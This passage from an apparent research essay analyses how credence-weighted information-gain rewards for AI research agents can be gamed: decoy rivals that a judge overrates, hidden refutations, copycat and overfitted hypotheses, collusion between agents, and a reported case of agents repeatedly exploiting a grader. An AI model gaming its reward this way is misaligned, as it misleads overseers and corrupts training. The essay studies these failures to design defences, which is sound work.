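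The 37.5% is a net figure, since about 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Some of the changes may be mistakes, because a loosely related finding can mislead a judge. Experts in neuroscience and social science who examined a sample of the hypotheses considered earlier findings informative for only 28% of the surprises (13 of 44 in one field and 8 of 32 in the other).

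Giving the judge the full record of earlier findings removed slightly fewer surprises than giving it only the 25 most similar ones. In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, the full record also used more than eight times as much text.

By itself, putting the updated beliefs into the reward barely changed how many real surprises the search found. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the system picked its next hypothesis, which it had previously done at random from a list of candidates. The new version skips a candidate if earlier findings move the judge's belief in it by more than 0.2, gives priority to candidates unlike those already tested, and removes rewordings as it goes. Together these changes produced 30.6% more surprises under the updated beliefs, or about 41 more in a run of 500. Removing rewordings accounted for a good part of this gain. The new version found 13.4% more surprises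 than the old search did when rewordings were removed from both.

Changing only the reward failed in AutoDiscovery, but it may not fail in training. In AutoDiscovery, the reward only steers the search between branches, and the model that writes the hypotheses stays the same. Training would change that model, so a judge with a record of earlier refutations could train it to stop repeating refuted hypotheses.

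### How well models forecast results

Calibration can correct a judge that is consistently overconfident, but not one that gives true and false hypotheses the same credences on average. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second, more serious problem in *SciPredict*. They asked 15 models, without web access, to predict the results of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models' accuracy ranged from 14 to 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts in the relevant subfields.

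The experts, however, were more accurate on questions they considered more predictable, from about 5% on those they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they stated. Calibrating such a judge would make all its credences roughly equal, which would let an agent earn reward from strawman rivals.

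The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts rated as predictable, so the questions differed in difficulty, but the models failed to identify the easier ones. Background knowledge chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while notes that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. An overseer who wants to give a judge more context should probably not have the judge write it.

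The newest models in that comparison were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Later results on other tasks are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

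A more recent model's estimates did help distinguish easier tasks from harder ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it judged it could settle, and state its chance of success on each. Its stated chances averaged 62% on the 87 valid problems, but it solved only 10% of them. When a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated chance 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

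Calibration could correct that kind of error. When the model's estimate was between 50 and 70%, it succeeded about 5% of the time, and when the estimate was 80 to 89%, it succeeded on three problems out of eight. An overseer could replace the estimates with the observed success rates, although nine successes in total are too few to make those rates reliable. The estimates were also for the model's own success, which depends on its skill as well as on the mathematics, since a conjecture that is almost certainly true can still be very hard to prove.

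The form of the question matters too. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. None of six models was right more than 53% of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when asked to pick the method that would achieve the advance from several options. The yes-or-no questions are harder partly because they require a guess about when researchers will publish. Even so, the gap is some reason to ask a judge to divide its credence among the hypotheses in the pool instead of asking about each one alone.

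### Asking for a verdict or scoring the text

Some researchers measure the probability a model assigns to the text of a hypothesis instead of asking the model how plausible it is. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, gave models the background and research question of 1,323 papers, each with the paper's real hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives. For seven small open models, they averaged the scores of the tokens in each hypothesis and took the highest-scoring hypothesis as the model's choice. This method picked the real hypothesis 33.0% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice. GPT-5, prompted to rank the same 16 candidates, put the real one first only 16.6% of the time.

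The comparison used one prompt and one commercial model, so it doesn't show that prompted judges are worse in general. The results also varied widely with the scoring formula. One version of the score reached 53.1% with a 1-billion-parameter model but 13.5% with another small model. Rajwal and colleagues note that experts wrote the real hypotheses, so these may read more fluently than the alternatives.

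*STRIVE* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, ranking four candidates by how plausible it was that each would carry out a described action. The best score based on token probabilities was ten percentage points below the weakest prompted judge and twenty below the strongest. Common words such as "doctor" tend to get a high probability whether or not they fit the action, and unusual candidates can still be plausible. The same problem could affect scientific hypotheses, since a correct but unfamiliar mechanism may be improbable as text.

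A text score measures how expected the words of a hypothesis are, so it isn't a credence, and it changes when someone rewords the hypothesis. The probability that a judge answers "true" does at least concern whether the hypothesis is true. An overseer could still use a text score as one input and learn from settled questions how to convert it into a credence.

A judge has to estimate how probable a rival is before the test, and much of its work would be recognising strawmen. None of these studies tested quite that task. Sehwag and colleagues asked for the results of new experiments, Gong and Castro Fernandez asked about correlations, and Rajwal and colleagues asked which hypothesis a paper's authors had pursued. Sehwag and colleagues also had experts check that the wrong options in their multiple-choice questions were scientifically sound, so their results show little about how models treat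 absurd ones.

Recognising strawmen is probably easier than forecasting experiments, and the reward doesn't need very precise credences. If a judge gives S a credence of at most 0.01 and R anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5, refuting R earns between 0.074 and 1 bit, at least five times the reward for refuting S. A judge that could make only this rough distinction would remove most of the reward for refuting obvious strawmen, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two serious rivals.

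### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging m judges then reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

Effective number of judges = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges count as | 50 judges count as | Limit for any number |
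|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces the randomness in how it picks its words, but a mistake in what it learned appears in every answer. If all 30 answers are "true", the Beta distribution becomes narrow, which indicates high confidence, even though the answers come from a single source.

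Treating correlated judges as independent can badly distort the reward. Suppose five judges start from even odds and each arrives at a credence of 0.2 for R, or odds of 1 to 4. An overseer who treated these as independent evidence would multiply the odds, getting 1 to 1,024, a credence of 0.001. If the judges are copies of one model, the credence should stay at 0.2, which is what averaging gives. The mistake would cut the reward for refuting R from 0.32 bits to 0.0014 and raise the reward for vindicating it from 2.3 bits to 10.

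Models from different developers can also be right or wrong on the same cases. In the first version of the text score that Rajwal and colleagues tested, all seven models picked the real hypothesis for 167 papers. If their successes had been independent, this would have happened for about one paper or none. Some of the overlap must come from papers with easy alternatives, and the figure doesn't show whether the models chose the same wrong answers on the rest. Even so, their seven votes can't be treated as independent.

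Wu and colleagues tested six models from four developers, and all six predicted on average that advances would come later than they did. The average error ranged from 5 to 36 months across the models, with a mean of 17 months, so pooling them would not have removed it. Part of the error arises because the benchmark includes only advances that had already happened by March 2026. Even a forecaster with reasonable expectations would look too late on a list that leaves out advances still to come.

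A different problem arises when the judge and the agent share beliefs. The agent expects its largest rewards from testing rivals that it finds more plausible than the judge does, but a judge with the same weights and data will usually agree with it. If both wrongly give R a credence of 0.01, the agent expects only 0.081 bits from a decisive test and has little reason to run it. If both overrate a rival that specialists have long dismissed, the agent earns a large reward for refuting it.

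A judge from another developer is a better choice than a second copy of the agent. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge hypotheses from GPT-4o, which is a different model but also from OpenAI. Even models from different developers train on much of the same published text, so they may still share errors. An overseer can measure this overlap by giving the agent and the candidate judges the same settled questions and comparing their errors. A slightly less accurate judge that makes different mistakes may improve the pooled credence more than another copy of the most accurate one. To catch mistakes that all the models learned from the same literature, the overseer needs evidence from outside it, such as new measurements.

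## Rivals written to look plausible to the judge

A judge that rates ordinary hypotheses well may still be wrong about most of the rivals that an agent submits during training. The agent's reward rises with the judge's credence in those rivals, so the agent gains by submitting ones that the judge overrates.

### The best of a hundred drafts

We can calculate the size of this effect using log-odds. A credence c has log-odds of ln [c / (1 − c)], so a credence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and a credence of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.6. Suppose the judge's log-odds equal the correct value, which a careful reader of all the recorded evidence would reach, plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The judge would then give a rival whose correct credence is 0.01 a credence between 0.002 and 0.043 about two thirds of the time.

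Now the agent drafts 100 rivals that all deserve a credence of 0.01 and submits the one with the highest rating. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's log-odds are about −4.60 + 1.5 × 2.51 = −0.83, which is a credence of 0.30. The formula gives a decisive test of this rival a value of 0.88 bits, compared with 0.081 bits at a credence of 0.01.

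| Drafts to choose from | Judge's credence in the winner | Expected gain of a decisive test | Realised gain if the test refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.0145 bits |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.22 bits | 0.051 bits |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.44 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.88 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.99 bits | 1.2 bits |

This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent may think it is submitting its best idea. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. In an example from the paper, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. Training can have this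 effect even if the agent writes only one draft per episode, because training reinforces whatever happened to get a high rating.

If the drafts differ in merit, choosing the top-rated one also finds better rivals. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. It shows that the fraction of the winner's lead that is real equals the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the drafts' correct log-odds vary as much as the judge's errors do, the best-rated of 100 gets a credence of about 0.67 but should get about 0.13. It is still a much more serious rival than the typical draft.

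Bell-curve errors are a relatively mild case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. With bell-curve errors, the measure loses its value very slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough, the options with the highest scores can be worse than those with merely high scores. For example, suppose the judge also makes an error of 6 nats on one draft in a hundred, which lifts a credence of 0.01 to 0.80. This hardly affects the judge's average accuracy, but an agent with 100 drafts has a 63% chance of finding at least one such error.

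Calibrating the judge on settled questions doesn't prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, yet the option it rates best is worthless, because the model's errors are largest where data are sparse. According to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores can also correlate well with quality across many questions because it recognises the easy ones, even if it can't rank the candidates for any one question. An agent choosing between drafts on a single research question depends on that ranking.

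### What the overseer learns from a refutation

A rival can get a credence of 0.30 for several reasons, and the reward for refuting it is 0.52 bits whatever the reason.

| Why the judge gives 0.30 | Right credence | What the overseer learns from the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Any informed reader would find the rival plausible | 0.30 | 0.52 bits |
| The agent has already refuted the rival but kept the result to itself | 0.30 on the recorded evidence, about 0 with the agent's result | 0.52 bits, which the earlier result would also have provided |
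| The judge is mistaken | 0.01 | 0.0145 bits |

If the rival is plausible to any informed reader, the reward is correct even though the agent chose the rival for its high rating.

The other two are decoy rivals if the agent expects them to fail. When the agent has hidden a refutation, the test still informs the overseer, as it would if the overseer held a mistaken belief. But the agent could have reported the first result without running the test again, so the second run is useful only as a replication. An agent with this incentive would privately run trials that take few resources and save the refutations for later. Taking every reading straight from the instrument's log prevents this as well.

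When the judge is mistaken, the experiment mostly removes an overestimate that the agent's own submission caused. The overseer learns almost nothing about the enzyme, but does learn that the judge overrates rivals of this kind, which is valuable if the overseer uses it to correct later ratings.

Decoys are another reason to prefer realised to expected information gain. Testing an honest rival with a credence of 0.30 earns the agent 0.88 bits on average under either rule. Testing a decoy with the same credence earns 0.88 bits under expected gain but 0.52 under realised gain. Even under realised gain, the agent could still earn more in total from decoys, because good open questions are scarcer than decoys.

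### Whether models recognise unsound proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested a related skill. It used 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Twelve models judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The reference answers came from the soundness scores ICLR's reviewers gave the full papers.

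With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. With a strict prompt to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval under the ordinary prompt multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by only 91.8 / 74.0 = 1.24. Under the strict prompt the factor is 1.82, so an approval is somewhat stronger evidence of soundness, but the overseer loses nearly two thirds of the sound proposals.

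The reviewers, unlike the models, had seen the results, which might explain some of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The models were better at spotting serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues put severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A judge like this would probably catch most strawmen and miss many decoys. However, the benchmark measures whether an experiment is well designed, and a well-designed experiment can test a very improbable hypothesis. The benchmark also covers only one field, and newer models may do better. But judges might do worse in training, because an agent would write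 its proposals to win their approval, and nobody wrote the benchmark's proposals that way.

### Correcting credences with a track record

A run of failed rivals can reveal decoys that no single refutation would, as with an agent that inflates its own credences. The overseer can record how often each proposer's rivals prove true and adjust the credences assigned to that proposer's later rivals.

Suppose the judge has rated 50 of an agent's rivals at about 0.30 and only one has proved true. With k true rivals out of n, the estimate (k + 1) / (n + 2) gives a success rate of 2/52, or 0.038, which is 2.37 nats below 0.30 in log-odds. The overseer subtracts 2.37 from the log-odds of the agent's later rivals. Refuting the next decoy rated 0.30 then earns 0.057 bits instead of 0.52.

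The correction also lowers the credence of serious rivals from the same agent. If the judge correctly gives one 0.5, the correction reduces this to 0.085. The reward for refuting it falls from 1 bit to 0.13, but the reward for confirming it rises from 1 bit to 3.55. Under realised gain, the agent then expects 1.84 bits from a decisive test, up from 1 bit before the correction. An agent with a poor record therefore has a reason to look for true rivals. Under expected gain, the same correction would cut the reward from 1 bit to 0.42 and discourage serious rivals along with decoys.

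Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of this correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The overseer moves each estimate towards the average for its kind, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. In the earlier example, where half the variation in ratings is real, this halves the winner's lead in log-odds and lowers its credence from 0.67 to the warranted 0.13. The overseer doesn't need to know how many drafts the agent discarded, as long as it uses the right average and noise level for that agent's drafts.

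The record should cover the rivals that the agent submitted, especially those with high ratings. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly checks calibration among the top-scored candidates for signs that selection has gone too far. The overseer would also have to keep a single record for all copies of a model. Otherwise, an agent could escape a bad record by starting as a new copy.

Even so, the record only describes the agent's past behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways in which optimising a measure can make it unreliable. Bayes' rule can handle selection among noisy estimates, which is the case modelled here, but not an agent that reaches unfamiliar cases or deliberately works against the measure. An agent could build up a good record with rivals it privately knows to be true, then use that record to make decoys more credible. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model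 Overoptimization* set such deliberate manipulation aside because its models were too weak for it. That assumption is no longer safe, so the best-of-100 calculation may well understate the problem.

### Limiting submissions

Limiting the number of drafts reduces overestimation, but the effect is weak unless the limit is very strict. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N). Cutting the drafts from 1,000 to 100 still leaves the winning draft with a credence of 0.30, and cutting them to 10 leaves it with 0.092. To keep the credence below 0.03, the overseer could allow at most two drafts.

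In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found much the same with real agents at Anthropic in 2026. Their nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A remote grader scored each submission by how much of the gap to a fully supervised model it closed. The best submission closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best of four existing methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning.

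The agents also exploited the grader in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and they found new ways after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely tight, at around 10 over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to exploiting the grader. This grader had the correct answers to compare against, which a judge of open hypotheses would lack.

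A limit also has to cover drafts that the agent screens before submitting. If the agent can run a copy of the judge, it can screen 100 drafts and submit only the best. If it has to screen them with a different model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's, the chosen draft's excess halves and the judge gives it a credence of 0.062 instead of 0.30. Keeping the judge secret helps, but the agent can still learn something about the judge from each reward, and a long training run contains many rewards.

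A minimum credence for entry would make matters worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* shows that accepting only proposals with good scores also selects for errors. If the overseer admits only rivals rated at least 0.10, about one in eighteen of the drafts that deserve 0.01 will be admitted, each overrated at least tenfold.

### Letting another agent write the rivals

The overseer could reward one agent for experiments and have another write the rivals, so that the experimenter can't raise its reward by wording a rival well. *WorldLLM* (2025) divides the work this way. It trains an experimenter by reinforcement learning to collect observations in a simulated world, while a separate LLM writes hypotheses to explain them.

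The second agent also needs a suitable reward, because if it shares the reward for refutations, it has the same reason to write decoys. The overseer could instead reward it only when a rival proves true, with log₂ (1 / c) bits for a rival with credence c. Its expected reward would then be zero for a decoy and 0.52 bits for a rival that deserves its credence of 0.30, and it would do best with rivals that the judge underrates. The arrangement fails if the two agents collude, which is a particular risk when they are copies of one model.

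A critic can also produce respectable objections on demand. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other that there is no connection. Both succeeded with defensible methods. Fa and Culjak still want agents to act as critics, since trying to break a claim now takes as little effort as trying to support it. But they argue that only new experiments can settle which account is right, not further analysis of the same data.

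The agent also loses some control over what it investigates, and a poor list of rivals can harm its training. Kriz and colleagues also trained their Twenty Questions model on a list containing only mammals. On that list, "Is it a mammal?" has an information gain of about zero, although it is a good question about animals in general. The model did worse than an untrained one at guessing other animals. It even did worse at guessing mammals than a model trained on a mixed list of the same size.

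### Paying on later credences

An overseer could delay part of the reward until a better-informed judge has rated the rival. This judge would need to see the original text and evidence but not the test result, because anyone who knew the result would give a refuted rival a credence near zero. A decoy chosen to exploit the first judge's errors has no advantage if the second judge's errors are independent, so its typical credence falls back to 0.01 and the reward for refuting it to 0.0145 bits. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the credence is 0.062 and the reward is 0.092 bits.

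Delaying rewards makes training less effective. A newer model may also have read about the result, which would make it unsuitable as a later judge. The overseer could limit the harm from delay by re-rating a random sample of rivals and adjusting only those rewards, but the agent would then still be rewarded for some decoys.

The nearest tested equivalent is Wen and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They moved two of the agents' ideas from chat data to mathematics and coding. One worked on both and the other only on mathematics. When they tried another top idea on a production model, the improvement was within the noise. An overseer who had given the full reward based on the first scores would have over-rewarded some of these ideas.

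### Requiring a mechanism and a risky prediction

The agent could also be required to explain how its rival would work and name a result that would be unlikely if the rival were false. For substrate inhibition, the mechanism might be that a second substrate molecule blocks the enzyme, and the prediction would be that the reaction rate falls by a stated amount above a stated concentration. This requirement excludes rivals too vague to be disproved and gives the overseer likelihoods to calculate with. It also makes a decoy harder to write, because every detail has to fit the existing data.

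Adding detail to a rival doesn't make it more probable. "The rate falls because a second molecule blocks the enzyme" can't be more probable than "the rate falls". A judge that raises its credence when a rival includes a mechanism therefore rewards the agent for adding one. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that any machine-detectable sign of quality will become a target once it is used to decide which research gets attention, and that no AI reviewer can be immune to gaming. Hullman supports automatic checks for basic integrity, such as fake citations or results that the code doesn't reproduce, but not their use to rank research by scientific value. On that view, the overseer could require every rival to include a mechanism without letting the mechanism raise the rival's credence.

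The requirement also excludes some serious rivals. A null hypothesis has no mechanism to state, and Bao and colleagues found that models already propose null hypotheses less often than scientists do. An exception for null hypotheses would fix this, but the requirement would still exclude other rivals that may be correct even though no one can explain them yet.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment seems to have used a credence-weighted reward to train an agent that also wrote its own rival hypotheses. So we don't know how quickly decoys would appear or how well any of these defences would work against them. Yu and colleagues have an LLM draft four hypotheses at a time and choose one based on how much progress it expects from each. They don't train the model on that choice, and *AutoDiscovery* doesn't train on its reward either.

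Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They trained LLMs on Twenty Questions. At each turn, the model being trained listed possible answers and estimated the reply its question would get if each were correct. A filter removed answers that contradicted earlier replies, and the rest counted equally. The reward combined the question's expected information gain over this list with a reward for winning. Training with this reward more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but raised that of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

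This reward depends on the model's own hypotheses, but training reinforces only the question, so the model has little direct incentive to list decoys. Hartmann and colleagues don't report any decoys. The filter would also remove many bad candidates, because in Twenty Questions anyone can check an animal against the earlier replies.

Kriz and colleagues compared their own method, which uses a fixed list of hypotheses and a separate model's estimates of the replies, with a version of this one that omits the reward for winning. Their method won more games about animals, plants and countries, and roughly as many about celebrities. They attribute part of the difference to the separate model's more reliable estimates. But they also trained their model to reason before asking a question and the other to ask directly, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harm came from letting the model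 supply its own hypotheses.

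## Weighting rivals by their fit to data already collected

A persuasive description can raise a judge's credence in a rival, but it can't change how well the rival predicts measurements already in the log. An overseer could therefore calculate credences from those measurements. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis h is

Weight(h) = p(h) × Z(h) / Σ p(j) × Z(j), summed over every hypothesis j in the pool.

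Here p(h) is the credence in h before any data, and Z(h) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the data so far under h. Most hypotheses contain unknown constants, such as the concentration at which substrate inhibition sets in. The likelihood depends on the values of these constants, so Z(h) is the likelihood averaged over a prior on those values.

Data can shrink a bad rival's weight very quickly. Suppose H1 gave each of 20 past observations three times the probability that a rival gave it. The likelihood ratio is then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. If the two started at even odds, the rival's weight is about 3 in ten billion, and refuting it once more earns less than a billionth of a bit. The strawman S claims that the reaction runs fastest with no substrate. Each run without substrate multiplies the odds against S by 9, so two such runs cut its weight from 0.5 to 0.012.

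### The Model Discovery Agent

*Model Discovery Agent*, which Kevin Murphy published in August 2026, describes a system that sets its weights this way. Murphy tested it on the enzyme benchmark of Kabra and colleagues, where the task is to find the law that gives a reaction's rate from seven settings, including substrate concentration, temperature and pH. The system starts with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to twelve more laws that an LLM proposes. It then repeats this cycle:

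1. A numerical routine fits the constants of every law to all the measurements so far.
2. The system scores each law by the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = N × ln(RSS / N) + C × ln N. N is the number of measurements, RSS the sum of the squared errors that remain after fitting, and C the number of fitted constants. Up to a term that is the same for every law, −BIC / 2 approximates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood.
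3. It multiplies each law's prior by exp(−BIC / 2) and rescales the products to add up to 1. By default all laws have the same prior.
4. It searches for the settings where the laws' predictions differ most, counting each law by its weight, and takes a measurement there.
5. If the best law still fits poorly, the LLM sees the errors and proposes six more laws. These enter with the same prior as the others, and the system scores them on all the past data. It keeps at most 24 laws.

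The LLM proposes the laws, and ordinary numerical routines calculate the fits, weights and forecasts. To save computing time, the fourth step maximises the weighted variance of the predictions as an approximation to expected information gain. Like the Box–Hill score, this variance has no upper limit.

After 25 measurements, the system's law passed the benchmark's accuracy test on new settings in 78.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab. LLM-AutoSciLab sometimes submitted no valid law, which counted as a failure, and its developers had tested it with larger budgets. But in the runs where Murphy could compare the two directly, the new system's squared error was less than a hundredth of LLM-AutoSciLab's. On twelve of the reactions, choosing measurements by weighted disagreement instead of at random cut the error after 15 measurements by about two thirds.

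The system also did well on two harder problems. It forecast blood glucose in simulated diabetes patients better than several standard statistical methods, though it tied with the simpler methods on insulin. It also forecast the responses of simulated neurons with random noise to new electrical stimuli better than an LLM that predicted them directly from the data.

These results show that the weights help the system find laws that predict well. Murphy cautions that the weights are not calibrated probabilities of having found the true mechanism, which a reward based on credence needs. The LLM in these experiments also received no reward for getting a law refuted.

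### The copycat

Suppose the agent writes a rival C, in which the rate follows H1 except at 31 °C and pH 6.2, where the reaction stops. If nobody has measured the rate under those conditions, C gives every past measurement the same probability as H1 does. Their marginal likelihoods are therefore equal, and with equal priors each has a weight of 0.5. The agent then measures at 31 °C and pH 6.2, finds the reaction running as usual, and earns 1 bit for refuting C, even though nobody believed C.

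Collecting more data first would hardly help. Seven settings with only two levels each give 128 combinations, and Murphy's system took 25 measurements, which would leave most combinations untested. The agent could therefore keep refilling the pool with new copycats, as it could with strawmen under equal weights, and earn another bit for each.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in the 1950s, as the "new riddle of induction". Call a stone "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before that date is both green and grue, so their observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for every other emerald. Goodman concluded that we can't tell from fit alone which patterns to extend to new cases. He argued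 that we trust "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions.

Rejecting every rival that agrees with all the past data would be a mistake. If all the earlier measurements were at low concentration, then R, the substrate-inhibition law, is like C in that it matched H1 on nearly everything so far and differs at a setting nobody has tried. A weight of 0.5 may be reasonable for R, and the overseer wants to reward an experiment that separates it from H1. The past data don't distinguish R from C, so the difference in their weights has to come from the prior.

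In a pool of H1 and one copycat, the copycat's weight is its share of the prior, however much data the overseer has. A uniform prior makes that share 0.5. If a judge gave C a prior of 0.001 and R a prior of 0.2, refuting C would earn 0.0014 bits and refuting R would earn 0.32 bits. The weights would then depend on a judge again, with the same weaknesses, although a judge should find an arbitrary exception like C's easier to spot than a well-written decoy. The overseer could also penalise C for the extra words needed to state its exception.

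After the start, Murphy's system asks for new laws only when the best law fits poorly. This rule would keep out some copycats, since nobody can add C while H1 fits well, but it would also keep out R. The system measures fit by the median error, which one large error in 25 measurements barely changes. If the rate really did drop at high concentration and only one measurement had been taken there, the system might not ask for a new law. Murphy acknowledges that using the median can delay new proposals after a single informative failure.

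### Rivals written after the data

The marginal likelihood has a second reading that shows what can go wrong. By the rules of probability, the probability of a whole series of measurements is a product of forecasts:

Z(h) = p(y₁|h) × p(y₂|y₁, h) × p(y₃|y₁, y₂, h) × …

Each factor is the probability that h assigned to one measurement, given only the measurements before it. A high Z(h) therefore means that h predicted the data well, provided that someone wrote h down before the data arrived. An agent that has already seen the measurements can get a high Z(h) by copying them into the hypothesis.

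Suppose there are 20 past readings with random errors, and H1 is true. A typical reading misses H1's prediction by about one standard deviation, so the squared errors, in those units, add up to about 20. The agent writes a rival N that predicts the 20 readings exactly and makes absurd predictions for every other setting. N's errors on the past readings are all zero. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihoods differ by half the sum of the squared errors, or about 10 nats, which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1 in N's favour. One decisive measurement at a new setting then refutes N and earns the agent about 14.4 bits.

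| Rival, compared with H1 alone | Likelihood ratio on 20 past readings | Weight | Reward for refuting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that loses 3 to 1 on every reading | 1 to 3.5 billion | 0.0000000003 | under a billionth of a bit |
| R, when all readings were at low concentration | about 1 to 1 | about 0.5 | about 1 bit |
| C, which copies H1 except at one untested setting | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
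| N, which copies the readings and their errors | 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 | 14.4 bits |

BIC doesn't prevent this, because it penalises constants that the system fits, and N's numbers are already in its formula.

Philosophers have long debated whether fitting a hypothesis to known data, which they call "accommodation", is worse than prediction. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober trace the difference to overfitting, or fitting random errors along with the pattern. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when nothing guards against overfitting. A scientist who wants a true theory has a reason to guard against it, but an agent rewarded for refuting rivals it proposed itself has an incentive to overfit them, because a closer fit to the existing data gives each rival more weight.

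The overseer can remove N's advantage by recording when the agent registered each hypothesis and counting only later data in its favour. This follows the prequential ("predictive sequential") approach, which Dawid (1984) set out for statistics in general in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. A forecaster predicts the next observation, sees it, and then predicts the one after that. As Dawid explains in *Prequential Analysis*, no observation contributes to its own forecast, so the method doesn't overstate how well the forecaster has learned.

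With registration, the overseer also doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what it knew, because a timestamp from the overseer's own computer makes it difficult to pass off accommodation as prediction. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, quotes the philosopher Gardner's view that doing this is a form of dishonesty "akin to fabricating experimental results".

An alternative is to ask whether the agent used an observation to form a hypothesis, regardless of when the observation was made. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that the early literature commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by time, whereas Hitchcock and Sober distinguish them by use. The second definition is fairer to a good theory that explains old facts, such as general relativity, which explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had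 known about for decades. But an overseer can't easily tell which data an LLM used, since it may have read them in training, whereas the date of registration is much easier to check.

The rule needs an entry weight for newcomers because it doesn't count their fit to the earlier data. If every newcomer enters at 0.01, N loses its huge advantage, and refuting it earns 0.0145 bits. C also enters at 0.01 and stays there as long as it agrees with H1. The overseer should still let old data count against a newcomer. Otherwise the agent could register S again at the full 0.01, long after the data had ruled it out.

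Under this rule, a correct new hypothesis needs extra experiments to prove itself. If it gives each observation three times the probability that H1 does, counting the 20 old observations would settle the matter at once, but starting from a weight of 0.01 it needs five new ones to overtake H1. That is a lot when the whole budget is 25 measurements. In Murphy's chemistry tests, letting the LLM add laws to the nine textbook ones raised the pass rate after 15 measurements by 33 percentage points, and by 40 points on reactions whose true law was not among the nine. The system scored all those additions on the full past data. Murphy didn't test the stricter rule, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain under it.

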